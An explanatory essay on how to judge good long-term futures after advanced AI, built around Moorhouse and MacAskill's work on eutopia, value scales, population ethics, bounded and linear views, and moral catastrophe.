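# What a good long-term future would be and how to recognize one

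## What the question is and what could answer it

The study of good long-term futures is a part of moral philosophy that draws on political theory and social science. Its questions are which of the futures open to a civilization would be best, how far the others fall short, and how anyone alive now could tell. Plato and Thomas More asked similar questions about a single city or island, while recent writers ask them about everything that might happen after humanity survives the arrival of advanced artificial intelligence, which could be an extremely long time.

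One test case is the "common-sense utopia" that Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) describe in *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought. In this future, a hundred billion people are alive at any time, on Earth or elsewhere as they choose, and all are wonderfully happy. They may do almost anything that doesn't harm others, and they can choose from a wide range of groups and cultures. Science advances without endangering the world. Bargaining has replaced war, nature has recovered, and animals and artificial beings suffer very little.

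Almost anyone would choose common-sense utopia over the present. It is harder to say how it compares with the other futures humanity might achieve. It might be nearly as good as a future can get, or it might hold a tiny fraction of the good that was available, without its inhabitants ever noticing. In a purely illustrative table, Moorhouse and MacAskill score it 0.8 on two moral views and 0.0001 on another, where 1 is about the best humanity could realistically do. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, the series that includes the essay, suggests that the step from today's world to common-sense utopia might be very small compared with the step from there to the best futures.

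### Good place and no place

The word "utopia" began as a pun. Thomas More, the English lawyer and humanist, coined it for the imaginary island in his *Utopia* (1516), from the Greek *ou*, "not", and *topos*, "place". His original title, *Nusquama*, means much the same in Latin, according to the Center for Thomas More Studies' *Notes and Commentary on Utopia* (2023). But the first syllable can just as easily be heard as *eu*, "good", and More's circle played on this. The four early editions that More had a hand in all carried a short poem under the name Anemolius, "the windy one". In it, the island boasts of having carried out with laws and men what Plato only sketched in words, and says its right name is therefore "Eutopie: a place of felicity", in the translation printed in The Open Utopia's *Anemolius, a Short Meter of Utopia*. Nobody knows for certain who wrote the poem, though two modern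 translators think More probably did.

Scholars of utopian writing have mostly kept both senses of the pun in "utopia", a good place and a place that doesn't exist. Lyman Tower Sargent defines a utopia as a non-existent society "described in considerable detail" that its author wanted readers to see as considerably better than their own (quoted in Perlego's *Utopia vs. Dystopia*, 2023). By that definition, a society has to be described to count as a utopia. Moorhouse and MacAskill use *eutopia* for any future of very high value, whatever form it takes and whether or not anyone has described it. According to a note in MacAskill's series, they avoid "utopia" because in ordinary use it implies a society that is perfect, unique or out of reach.

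In *Picture Imperfect*, the historian Russell Jacoby (2005) calls most utopian authors "blueprint" utopians, who "map out the future in inches and minutes". In More's *Utopia*, for example, old and young sit at supper in alternating groups of four, the meal opens with a reading from an improving book, and the islanders make their chamber pots of gold to show their contempt for the metal. Jacoby contrasts these authors with a smaller group of "iconoclastic" utopians, such as the German philosopher Ernst Bloch, who hoped for a better society but refused to depict it. A blueprint utopia, in the sense that matters for politics, is a detailed design of an ideal society that its author wants people to build.

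We judge a blueprint by whether the plan is sound and whether people who followed it would get what the designer promised, but we judge a eutopia only by how good it is. Builders could follow a blueprint exactly and end up with a mediocre world, and a near-best future could come about without anyone having designed it. People can therefore reason about eutopia, and even about how to approach it, while knowing almost nothing about its layout. That is the idea behind viatopia, MacAskill's name in Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) for an intermediate society on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be.

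### Putting a number on a future

If we judge futures by their value, we need to define "very high" value. Moorhouse and MacAskill start from a *best feasible future*, one that humanity would reach if things went exceptionally well. If all possible futures were ranked from worst to best and weighted by probability, a best feasible future would be at the 99.99th percentile or above, so the chance of doing as well is only about one in ten thousand. A *near-best future*, or *eutopia*, has at least 90% of the value of a best feasible future, and a *mostly-great future* has at least 50%.

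The benchmark of the best feasible future depends on whose probabilities define it. If each reader used her own, she could never discover that she had been wrong about how good that future is. And if the benchmark shifted with events, anything that improved every possible future would raise the benchmark by the same amount. A note in MacAskill's series therefore appeals to a "pseudo-objective" distribution, meaning the probabilities that someone far better informed than anyone today, but still unable to predict the outcomes of chaotic processes, would assign. Nobody has that distribution. The benchmark is clear enough to reason with, but any claim that some future is worth a third of the best one is quite vague.

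The percentages also need a unit, and here Moorhouse and MacAskill use gambles. They set extinction at 0, where extinction means that the human population falls to zero and no morally valuable successor replaces it. They set a best feasible future at 1. Now take some future *F* that lies between them, and compare getting *F* for certain with a gamble that gives a best feasible future with probability *p* and extinction otherwise. When *p* is close to 1 the gamble is better. When *p* is close to 0, *F* is better. At some point in between the two are equally good, and the value of *F* is the *p* at that point:

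$$v(F) = p \times 1 + (1-p) \times 0 = p$$

A future worth 0.5 is as good as a gamble with equal chances of a best feasible future and extinction. Futures worse than extinction get negative numbers. If common-sense utopia is worth 0.8, it is better than any gamble between a best feasible future and extinction that has less than an 80% chance of the best. If it is worth 0.0001, a one in ten thousand chance of the best, with extinction otherwise, would be just as good, and a one in a thousand chance would be ten times better. Stated as a gamble, the low score sounds outlandish, and Moorhouse and MacAskill concede that it does not seem intuitively obvious to them either.

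The method comes from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who used it to measure one person's preferences. Moorhouse and MacAskill apply it to what is better impartially, and it works only for moral views that meet four conditions:

- **Completeness:** for any two prospects, either one is better or they are equally good.
- **Transitivity:** if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.
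- **Independence:** mixing the same third prospect into both sides, at the same odds, leaves their ranking unchanged.
- **Continuity:** some odds always exist at which a gamble between the best and the worst of three prospects is exactly as good as the middle one.

Many people's views would violate one of these conditions. Someone who thinks that no chance of extinction, however small, is worth taking to improve an already good future violates continuity, so there is no *p* for her. Someone who thinks a contemplative civilization and a scientific one cannot be ranked violates completeness. Moorhouse and MacAskill do not call such views unreasonable, but set them aside because the scale cannot represent them.

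Even for people who do fit the scale, the gamble is easy to misread. Calling a gamble better than a sure thing means that it is the one to hope for. A person may hope for the gamble and still think it very wrong to choose it, since everyone else would bear the risk. People may also refuse the gamble for different reasons. One may think common-sense utopia is about as good as things get, while another hates risking everything at once, yet both would assign common-sense utopia a high value. Gut reactions to these gambles are therefore rather weak evidence about how much better the best futures would be.

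The 50% line isn't special, since moving from 10% to 20% of the value is worth as much as moving from 45% to 55%. It matters where the likely futures lie on the scale, because that affects whether preventing catastrophe or improving the surviving futures would gain more. In an example MacAskill gives, with figures close to his own views, humanity has an 80% chance of avoiding catastrophe this century, and the future it then gets is worth 10% of the best. Removing all the risk of catastrophe would add 20 percentage points to the chance of a future worth 0.1, a gain of 0.02. Bringing the surviving futures up to full value would gain 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72, which is 36 times as much. If the surviving futures were instead worth 90% of the best, removing the risk would gain 0.18 and perfecting those futures would gain only 0.08.

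The philosopher Nick Bostrom's "Maxipok" principle holds that anyone who cares about the long term should make reducing existential risk (the risk of extinction or a comparable permanent loss) their overriding aim. The principle fits the second set of numbers better. MacAskill and Assadi (2026) argue in *Beyond existential risk* that it rests on an assumption that most futures are either nearly worthless or nearly the best. If so, the middle of the scale would hardly matter.

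### What makes one life go well

Every number on the scale depends on a moral view, and moral views disagree first about what is good for a single person. Philosophers use *wellbeing* for whatever is good for someone in itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives pleasure and friendship as examples. The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) explains that wealth does not count because it is valuable only as a means to something else. Philosophers usually divide theories of wellbeing into three families, following Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

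Hedonists think that pleasant experience makes a life go better, unpleasant experience makes it go worse, and everything else matters only through its effect on experience. If two people feel exactly the same throughout their lives, but one has real friends and the other has friends who are pretending, a hedonist has to say that both lives went equally well. In the description of common-sense utopia, a hedonist cares about the words "wonderfully happy" and wants to know whether some other arrangement would produce more happiness or a stronger kind.

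Preference-satisfactionists, whom Parfit calls desire-fulfilment theorists, think that a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants over her life as a whole. If she wants sincere friends, false ones make her life worse even if she never finds out. This theory suits the freedom in common-sense utopia well. Its weakness concerns where wants come from. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that future people might engineer their own preferences, and their children's, to be highly satisfied with mediocre circumstances. The theory seems to imply that their lives would go well.

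Objective-list theorists think that some things are good for people whether or not they want them. The standard examples are knowledge, friendship and the appreciation of beauty, usually along with pleasure. A persistent difficulty is explaining why an item belongs on the list. Objective-list theorists would need to know more about common-sense utopia before judging it, because its description includes scientific progress and a choice of cultures but doesn't mention art or love.

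The three theories agree for most practical purposes today, because money, health and education tend to improve a life on any of them. Moorhouse and MacAskill regard this agreement as an accident of present circumstances. A civilization able to design new kinds of minds could produce bliss without knowledge, or satisfied desires with little feeling. They compare the theories to curves that pass through the same few points but can diverge widely beyond them. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* argues against Parfit's threefold division and proposes a larger classification to replace it.

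### How many lives, and how good

Even if people agreed about wellbeing, they would still need to explain why common-sense utopia should have a hundred billion people rather than a thousand times more, or fewer but happier ones. Population ethics is the branch of moral philosophy that compares populations of different sizes. An example shows how its main views differ. Suppose a wellbeing of 0 means a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it. World A has one billion people, each with a wellbeing of 100, and World B has a hundred billion people, each with a wellbeing of 2.

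On the *total view*, a population is as good as the sum of the wellbeing in it. World A scores 100 (counting people in billions) and World B scores 200, so B is better. The view is simple, and the value of a life doesn't depend on how many others there are. It also implies that for any population of excellent lives, some much larger population of lives barely worth living is better, which Parfit named the Repugnant Conclusion. If everyone in common-sense utopia lived at 100, a population of just over ten trillion people at a wellbeing of 1 would be better. MacAskill finds the arguments for the total view fairly strong. Yet in Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026) he lists other consequences that he finds very hard to accept, including that the best use of any fixed stock of resources would be to make vast numbers of identical copies of a few kinds of being.

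On *critical-level views*, a life adds value only to the extent that its wellbeing exceeds some positive level, and a life below that level subtracts value. If the level is 5, World A scores 95 and World B scores minus 300, so B is worse than an empty world. These views avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, but they imply that people who are glad to be alive can make the world worse by existing. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that a future full of happy but very short-lived beings might count as negative.

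*Variable-value views* combine total and average wellbeing. In one simple version, the value of a population is its average wellbeing multiplied by 10*n*/(*n* + 10), where *n* is the number of people in billions. When the population is small, the multiplier is close to *n*, so the view gives nearly the same results as the total view. When it is very large, the multiplier levels off near 10, so value depends almost entirely on the average. World A scores about 91 and World B about 18. Supporters have to accept that the value of adding one more happy person depends on how many others exist, including people she will never affect.

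Philosophers are still adding to these options. In April 2026, MacAskill published a draft of the Saturation View, which he is developing with the philosopher Christian Tarsney. On this view, variety is valuable because each further experience that closely resembles existing ones eventually adds less value.

### What could count as evidence

No observation settles which of these views is right, but several kinds of inquiry can help answer parts of the question. One is formal argument, which tests whether a set of beliefs is consistent. For example, someone contradicts herself if she accepts the total view but denies that a large enough number of barely good lives could be better than common-sense utopia. The argument does not show which belief she should give up.

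Fiction and thought experiments test people's reactions to imagined societies. A novel can show whether a supposedly ideal society appeals to a reader or repels her, and sometimes she learns what her own ideal left out. These reactions are fallible, and Moorhouse and MacAskill compare them to the hedonic treadmill, the tendency to think that one more thing would make life almost perfect and then to reset one's expectations on getting it. A future that looks near-best now might look quite improvable to the people living in it. Their contentment wouldn't prove that it was near-best either, since people can be content with a world that lacks something they never thought to want. Religious traditions and the long political argument over utopias add ideals that whole communities have kept for centuries, and objections from people who saw what happened when someone tried to impose such an ideal.

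Communities founded on utopian principles test feasibility on a small scale. If a few hundred people share all their property for forty years, then sharing property is possible for people like them in groups of that size. Whether a hundred billion people could or should do the same is a separate question.

Surveys are the most direct way to learn what people now alive say they want from the future, but respondents have not seen the futures they are asked about. They also handle scale badly. In studies of giving to charity, the amount people will pay often barely changes with the size of the benefit, so a survey is a poor way to learn whether a future a thousand times larger would be a thousand times better.

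Indicators of national or global flourishing measure whatever their designers define as flourishing. A hedonist would build an index from reports of how people feel, and an objective-list theorist would add schooling, friendship and perhaps access to art. The two indexes could move in opposite directions in the same country in the same year, and the data alone would not show which one was the right measure.

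## How much of the possible value a future must capture

Formal argument can show which moral views place common-sense utopia near the top of the scale, though it cannot settle which view is right. Moorhouse and MacAskill divide moral views into two groups. On an *easygoing view*, a wide range of futures comes close to the best. For example, someone who thinks all peaceful, rich and free societies are about equally good would give a high score to common-sense utopia and to thousands of variations on it. On a *fussy view*, only a narrow range of futures comes close. Someone who thinks the future should contain as much happiness as the universe can support holds a fussy view, because nearly every future would fall far short of that.

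They define a view as fussy if a mostly-great future (one worth at least half of a best feasible future) would be very unlikely, with a chance below 1%, say, given that humanity survives and people try no harder than they do today to bring about the good *de dicto*. Pursuing the good de dicto means pursuing whatever is best because it is best, rather than pursuing particular things one already likes. A fussy view doesn't imply that the future will go badly, because people might try harder than they do today and succeed.

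Moorhouse and MacAskill then sort views by how the greatest achievable value changes as a civilization gains resources, meaning matter, energy, space and time. On a *linear view*, doubling the resources doubles the value a civilization could achieve, without limit. On a *bounded view*, value cannot rise above some ceiling. They set aside two other kinds of view, which they think share most of the problems of linear and bounded views. On superlinear views, each extra galaxy is worth more than the last, so it could be worth accepting a high risk of extinction to settle space slightly sooner. On sublinear views without a ceiling, each extra galaxy is worth less than the last, but the total never stops growing.

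### Linear views: nearly everything, used nearly perfectly

The total view, which adds up everyone's wellbeing, is the standard linear view. Linear views are *separable* at large scales, meaning each region of space and time adds its own value to the total regardless of what happens elsewhere, so a second galaxy full of happy people is worth as much as the first.

Humanity could reach about 20 billion galaxies. If a best feasible future uses nearly all of them, an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would be worth about one 20-billionth as much. Common-sense utopia would be worth far less, because Moorhouse and MacAskill treat it as confined to our solar system. They put the number of reachable stars at 10<sup>22</sup>, so it would be worth about 10<sup>-22</sup> of the best feasible future even if it used its one star perfectly. The 0.0001 in their illustrative table is a placeholder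 for a much smaller number.

A civilization has to both reach the galaxies and use them well. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that value per unit of resources is probably *fat-tailed*, meaning that a few uses are far better than typical ones. Suppose that one way in a thousand of using a star yields 1,000 units of value and every other way yields 1. A civilization that picked at random would average about 2 units per star, which is 0.2% of the best. If the yields instead ran evenly from 0 to 1,000, the same civilization would average 500, and its future would be mostly-great. The argument therefore depends heavily on the claim about fat tails.

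The evidence for the claim is indirect. Wealth, city sizes, citations of scientific papers and the cost-effectiveness of global health programmes all have fat tails, but these are measures of success or usefulness rather than of what is good in itself. As evidence about experience, Moorhouse and MacAskill quote Bertrand Russell, who wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the joy of love. Dostoevsky made a similar claim about the bliss he felt with his epilepsy. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that both men were exaggerating. They also cite a preliminary survey by Gómez-Emilsson and Percy (2023), which asked people to compare their most intense experience with their second most intense. Over half said the first was at least twice as intense. This suggests a long tail in how intense people remember their experiences being, but it doesn't show how much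 happiness a planet's worth of matter could produce in minds designed differently from ours.

They add that uncertainty about the tail is enough to make the expected distribution fat-tailed. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the best use is 1,000 times as good as a typical one, and a 90% chance that it is only twice as good. The expected value of the best use is then about 102 times that of the typical one, so the expected loss from typical uses is very large. But there is still a 90% chance that typical uses achieve half of what is possible, so uncertainty is a better reason to care about the tail than to believe that a typical future falls far short.

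A note in MacAskill's series raises a possible exception. A total utilitarian might care most about the chance of producing an infinite amount of value. Civilization would try the most promising routes first, so each extra galaxy would add less to that chance. The view would still be fussy, because civilization would have to pursue something very specific and unusual.

### Fanaticism and the case for a ceiling

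Linear views imply that a gamble with a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, and extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. If we measure value by the number of stars, the gamble is about 10<sup>17</sup> times better. Many people find this absurd. Philosophers use the term *fanaticism* for the willingness to rank tiny chances of vast value above excellent certainties.

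Beckstead and Thomas's *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (2023) shows how hard it is to avoid preferring tiny chances of enormous rewards. A dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives a hundred years with probability 0.999<sup>2</sup>, and so on. Each swap multiplies the reward by ten and cuts its probability by only 0.1%, so each looks like a good deal. After 50,000 swaps, the person holds a ticket for 10<sup>50,000</sup> happy years that has less than a one in 10<sup>21</sup> chance of working, and she dies that night.

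Any theory of uncertain prospects must be reckless, timid or non-transitive. A *reckless* theory ranks an arbitrarily tiny chance of a large enough reward above any sure thing. A *timid* theory allows someone, at some point, to refuse to swap one ticket for another, however much the swap increases the reward and however little risk it adds. A *non-transitive* theory approves every swap in the series but denies that the last ticket is better than the first.

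If we rank prospects by expected value and value has no ceiling, our choices will be reckless. For any sure reward and any probability *p* above zero, some other reward is more than 1/*p* times as good, so a chance *p* of getting it has the higher expected value. A ceiling on value prevents this, but it makes a view timid, because at some point ten times as many happy years would hardly be worth more.

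Timid theories have problems too. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a plan with a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. A change to the plan would save 10,000 lives instead, except that in 1% of the cases where the original would have worked, it saves only 999. The changed plan seems clearly better. After a thousand such changes, the plan has a 9.9% chance of saving 10<sup>1003</sup> lives and otherwise saves none. Someone with a timid theory may have to say that this is no better than the original plan, and then she has to reject one of the thousand changes. Beckstead and Thomas also argue that on a reckless theory, any chance of an infinite reward, however small, is better than every guaranteed finite one.

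### A ceiling on the value of the universe

To see how a ceiling changes the scores, let *x* be an amount of good measured in common-sense utopias, and let its value be

$$v(x) = \frac{x}{x+1}$$

One common-sense utopia is then worth 0.5, nine are worth 0.9, and no number of them is worth more than 1. This function is *concave*, meaning each extra unit adds less than the one before. Many other functions would also work.

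The most natural bounded view applies the function to the universe as a whole. But according to leading cosmological theories, the universe is far larger than the part we can observe, and possibly infinite. If so, it very likely contains a huge number of other civilizations. Suppose they have already produced as much good as 10<sup>30</sup> common-sense utopias. Adding one more raises *v* by about 10<sup>-60</sup>, and filling all 10<sup>22</sup> reachable stars raises it by about 10<sup>-38</sup>. The scale measures how a future compares with the best that humanity could do, so common-sense utopia scores the ratio of these two increases, 10<sup>-22</sup>, which is the same score it gets on a linear view. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that a ceiling on the value of the universe makes no practical difference, because the curve is almost straight over the short stretch that humanity can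 affect.

This step depends on the universe being full of value elsewhere. If Earth's civilization were the only one, the ceiling would apply only to what humanity produced, and common-sense utopia could score highly. Beckstead and Thomas separately object to such ceilings on the grounds that the importance of lifting hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty shouldn't shrink to almost nothing because things went well in remote galaxies long ago.

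### A ceiling on the difference humanity makes

A bounded view can avoid both problems if the ceiling applies only to the difference humanity makes, whatever happens elsewhere. The result then depends on how the view combines good things, such as flourishing lives, with bad things, such as lives of suffering.

One way is to treat them *separately*, by applying the function to the goods and to the bads and then subtracting. The other is to treat them *jointly*, by subtracting the bads from the goods first and applying the function to what remains. With *g* units of good and *b* units of bad, and with losses mirroring gains so that *v*(−*x*) = −*v*(*x*), the two rules are

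$$V_{\text{separate}} = v(g) - v(b) \qquad\qquad V_{\text{joint}} = v(g-b)$$

Suppose humanity can produce either 10 units of good and 1 of bad, or 5 units of good and no bad.

| | 10 good, 1 bad | 5 good, 0 bad |
|---|---|---|
| Separate | 0.909 − 0.5 = 0.409 | 0.833 |
| Joint | *v*(9) = 0.9 | 0.833 |

On the separate view, the smaller and purer future is about twice as good. The extra five units of good add little because the total is already near the ceiling, while the first unit of bad has its full effect. On the joint view, the mixed future is better.

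At the scale of the universe, the two rules give vastly different results. Suppose a civilization puts all 10<sup>22</sup> reachable stars to good use except for one, which it fills with suffering. That one star is the same share of the total as a few millionths of a cent is of the world's wealth today (about $400 trillion). On the separate view, the goods score almost exactly 1 and the bads score 0.5, so the future scores just below 0.5 and is not mostly-great. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that separate views are fussy as well, because almost any trace of bad keeps a future from being mostly-great, even though reaching enough good is easy.

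A defender of the separate view could let value level off much later, so that a future with 1% of its stars full of suffering still scores about half. With a function of the same shape, the halfway point would then have to lie at about 10<sup>20</sup> common-sense utopias instead of one. Each common-sense utopia would be worth about 10<sup>-20</sup>, and reaching half of the ceiling would take the best use of some 200 million galaxies. This gives up the judgement that made a low ceiling attractive. She could instead give the bads a flatter curve than the goods, but then the first star system of misery would count for far less than the first star system of happiness. If anything, most people would weigh them the other way round, so this version is even more contrived.

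On the joint view, a civilization could fill 40% of its stars with misery and 60% with flourishing and still score almost exactly 1. It is the only clearly easygoing view in Moorhouse and MacAskill's classification.

### Objections to the easygoing view

Moorhouse and MacAskill raise three objections to the joint view. The one they call "scale tipping" starts from a future with a million galaxies of suffering and just enough galaxies of happiness to cancel it. On the joint view, this future is exactly as good as extinction. Adding one common-sense utopia around a single star would make it mostly-great, and adding eight more would make it eutopia. It seems bizarre that a change too small for anyone in the other galaxies to notice could make so much difference.

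They also argue that the view tends to favour extinction if there is no limit to how bad a future can be. In their illustration, the worst feasible future could be 10,000 times as bad as the best is good, so a one in 10,000 chance of the worst would cancel out a near-certainty of the best. Extinction would then often look safer than survival, unless aliens would settle our part of the universe in our place and run an even greater risk of doing terrible things.

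A floor avoids that conclusion but creates another problem. Suppose that *v* has a floor at −1 and that the world already contains 999 units of net suffering, so its value is −0.999. A gamble that is equally likely to cancel all this suffering or multiply it a trillionfold has an expected value of about −0.5, so on this view taking it is much better than leaving things as they are.

The remaining objection concerns *stochastic dominance*, the principle that one option should be better than another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some of them. Suppose the rest of the universe contains either 0 or 10 units of good, with equal chances. A steady project would add 10 units in either case. A variable project would add 21 units if the rest contains 0, and 1 unit if it contains 10.

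The steady project gives the universe an even chance of ending up with 10 or 20 units, and the variable project gives it an even chance of 11 or 21. But the function applies only to the difference humanity makes, so the steady project scores 0.91 and the variable project averages 0.73. Someone who holds this view has to hope for the steady project, even though it gives a worse spread of outcomes for the universe.

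Of these objections to easygoing views, only scale tipping is specific to the joint view. The stochastic dominance problem arises for any view with a ceiling on the difference humanity makes, including the fussy separate view. The problems with very bad futures also arise for other bounded views, and Moorhouse and MacAskill's summary of the essay, *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, describes them as a difficulty for any view that is bounded above. These two objections are reasons to doubt low ceilings in general, so they support linear views as much as they count against easygoing ones. Anyone who finds fanaticism worse than these problems still has a reason to keep a low ceiling. For them, the choice between separate and joint aggregation depends largely on scale tipping and on how much a small amount of bad should matter.

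### Averaging across moral views

Few people are certain of any of these views. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider someone who divides her confidence equally among a linear view with no ceiling or floor, a view with both, and a joint view with a ceiling but no floor. They score four outcomes as follows.

| | No ceiling or floor | Ceiling and floor | Ceiling only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible future | 1 | 1 | 1 |
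| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible future | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

The average score of common-sense utopia is (0.0001 + 0.8 + 0.8)/3, about 0.533. Guaranteeing it would be as good as a gamble with roughly a 53% chance of the best feasible future (Moorhouse and MacAskill give 54%). By this calculation, common-sense utopia barely counts as mostly-great, and moral uncertainty seems to have made her fairly easygoing.

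But taking the average assumes that the distance from extinction to the best feasible future is equally large on all three views, and nothing in the views supports that assumption. Multiplying every score on one view by 10,000 would give that view far more influence over the average without changing any of its rankings, much as switching from metres to centimetres doesn't change anyone's height.

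Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate the stakes with a choice between two options. A safety-focused option gives a 5% chance of eutopia, a 90% chance of common-sense utopia and a 5% chance of extinction. An upside-focused option gives a 70% chance of eutopia, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. For a rough calculation, we can score eutopia as the best feasible future and dystopia as the worst.

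| | Safety-focused | Upside-focused |
|---|---|---|
| No ceiling or floor | 0.05 | 0.6 |
| Ceiling and floor | 0.77 | 0.6 |
| Ceiling only | 0.77 | −999.3 |
| Average, with extinction-to-best equal on all views | 0.53 | −332.7 |
| Average, with views matched in pairs | 167.5 | 1,667.1 |

In the first average, the upside-focused option is far worse than extinction, entirely because of the −10,000 in the ceiling-only column. For the second average, Moorhouse and MacAskill compare the views two at a time. The view with no ceiling or floor and the ceiling-only view treat suffering the same way, so the worst feasible future should be equally bad on both. We therefore multiply every score on the view with no ceiling or floor by 10,000. The ceiling-only view and the view with both limits treat positive futures the same way, so their scores stay as they are. The upside-focused option is then about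 ten times better than the safety-focused one. It would stay ahead unless she found the ceiling-only view about five and a half times as credible as the view with no ceiling or floor.

Another method scales each view so that its scores are equally spread out over some fixed range of possible outcomes. The two options then score almost the same, with the safety-focused option slightly ahead.

Moorhouse and MacAskill reject the first scale because it depends on how big the universe is. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the reachable universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought. On a linear view, that discovery made the best feasible future vastly better. If the best feasible future must still score 1, every project of a known size falls to less than a billionth of its former value on the scale. The linear view would then hardly matter for decisions about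 such projects. That would be a strange result of learning that more was possible, because the linear view gives size the most weight.

On the scales they find more plausible, the gap between extinction and the best feasible future is larger on the linear view than on the bounded ones, so the combined judgement is fussy too. But they call comparisons between moral views "very thorny" and don't draw a firm conclusion. A note in MacAskill's series contains an argument in the other direction. Before learning what the world is like, people with unbounded views would most want influence in worlds where even more value is possible than in ours, perhaps an infinite amount, so they might have very little influence in this one.

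Averaging also brings back fanaticism. Beckstead and Thomas argue that if we handle uncertainty about value by maximising expected utility, any confidence in a reckless theory makes our decisions reckless. Someone who is 99% sure that value has a ceiling would still chase tiny chances of enormous value, because her 1% credence that it doesn't would outweigh everything else once the possible reward was large enough. She could avoid this by not averaging, but she would then need another way to choose when her moral views disagree.

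### Rejecting the scale

The classification relies on the same assumptions as the gamble-based scale, including completeness, which requires that any two futures can be ranked. A note in Moorhouse and MacAskill's essay calls completeness "a very substantive assumption" that needs further work. If many excellent futures cannot be ranked against one another, there may be no definite best feasible future, and so no answer to whether common-sense utopia is half as good as the best. Someone who holds this view might be content with a wide range of futures, and so be easygoing in a way no score could measure. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention a result by Erik Carlson that some incomplete views still allow measurement, so incompleteness need not rule out all comparisons of how much value futures have.

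Other readers may accept that futures can be ranked and trust their reaction to a gamble. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* describes a choice between common-sense utopia for certain and a 10% chance of the best possible future, with extinction in a few hundred years otherwise. Moorhouse and MacAskill share the intuition favoring common-sense utopia, but they argue that it is mistaken because the moral theories that fit it have worse problems elsewhere. An easygoing reader can reply that they are more confident in the intuition than in any of the principles used against it.

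But she will find it hard to build a theory on it. Ignoring very small probabilities would deal with the devil's tickets, but a 10% chance isn't small. Being cautious about risk doesn't help much either. Even if she gave a 10% chance the weight of a 1% chance, the gamble would still be about 10<sup>20</sup> times better than common-sense utopia, with value linear in the number of stars. Beckstead and Thomas point out that, in general, this sort of caution doesn't prevent recklessness unless there is also a limit on how much an outcome can matter. So she needs a limit low enough that a single solar system gets most of the way to it.

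In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse (2026) describes a more personal position that he thinks is "not totally doomed". Someone might want her own part of the universe to go as she hopes, and want the rest only to avoid what she finds morally repugnant. This position is easygoing about the good, but how easygoing it is overall depends on how much repugnance elsewhere she could tolerate. If one bad star system in 10<sup>22</sup> were enough to ruin the future for her, she would be as fussy as anyone with a separate view.

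Moorhouse also warns of a "missing mood" in the way he and MacAskill score futures. A future worth a tiny fraction of the best one would still have real joy, freedom and discovery, and could contain far more good than people have enjoyed in all of history so far. Its low score can make it sound as if almost nothing in it mattered.

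## How one moral mistake could cost most of the value

History shows more concretely than formal arguments about ceilings and galaxies what might be wrong with a future that everyone in it likes. Many past societies had terrible faults that few of their members noticed. The philosopher Evan Williams (2015) argues in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* that our own society probably does too. He defines a moral catastrophe as serious, large-scale wrongdoing for which many members of society share responsibility. Americans who owned no slaves but bought the products of slave labor took part in one.

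Williams argues partly by induction. Nearly every society we know of has oppressed people for their race, sex, religion or birth, exploited foreigners, or routinely tortured prisoners, and he suspects many of the people responsible sincerely thought they were doing right. The Romans considered themselves civilized because they had abolished human sacrifice, but they still crucified people and kept slaves. Williams thinks the first generation to get everything right will probably have parents who got nearly everything right, but his own parents grew up when Americans took racial segregation for granted. He admits that he is not a historian and that his claim about sincerity is largely an impression. He also assumes that there are moral facts to be mistaken about.

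Williams's other argument is that there are many ways to go wrong. Suppose we are 95% confident in each of 15 independent claims, such as that our prisons, our treatment of animals and our response to world poverty are not catastrophically wrong. The chance that all 15 are true is 0.95<sup>15</sup>, or about 46%. Williams thinks the real chance is lower, partly because some of the possible errors exclude each other (we can't be punishing criminals both too harshly and too leniently). But other errors would tend to occur together. Someone who is wrong about how much distant strangers matter could be wrong about poverty, immigration and war. If the 15 claims were either all true or all false, the chance of an error would be only 5%.

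Moorhouse and MacAskill use "moral catastrophe" differently, to mean a very large loss of value, whether or not anyone did wrong. A society can therefore suffer one just by falling far short of what it could have been. They think people with most moral outlooks should see one in the world today. For cosmopolitans it is the deaths of millions of children each year from easily preventable diseases, for opponents of abortion it is over 70 million abortions a year, and for socialists it is extreme inequality and alienated work. Moorhouse and MacAskill emphasise the misery of tens of billions of farmed animals every year, which may outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing.

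These outlooks contradict one another, so they can't all be right. Some of the complaints are about poverty and conflict, which greater wealth might end. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that a bad present can be close to a very good future, as when someone's life is going well apart from chronic pain and their doctors have just found a cure. Their argument therefore depends on errors that could persist in a rich, free and contented world.

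### Errors that contented people could make

A civilization could lose most of its potential value by getting its population size wrong. On the total view, this might happen if it stayed small when it could have supported far more people, however happy its members were. The loss could be easy to overlook, because nobody misses people who never existed. On a critical-level view, growing could be the mistake if the extra people had only modestly good lives.

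A moral mistake may affect the most individuals if it concerns digital beings, meaning minds that run on computers. MacAskill expects almost all future beings to be digital, because they could reproduce quickly and travel between stars much more easily than humans. If people own digital beings as they now own software, those beings may be much worse off than they could have been, even if they never suffer. Owning them might also be wrong in itself, even if they enjoy their work. On views that give digital beings moral status, owning them could lose most of the value of the future.

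But if digital beings had full rights, including the vote, their growing numbers would soon give them nearly all the voting power. Someone who thinks human values are especially important might say that almost everything worthwhile had been lost. MacAskill has no settled answer. He expects people to give digital beings too few rights, partly because companies that profit from owning AI systems would train them not to ask for any.

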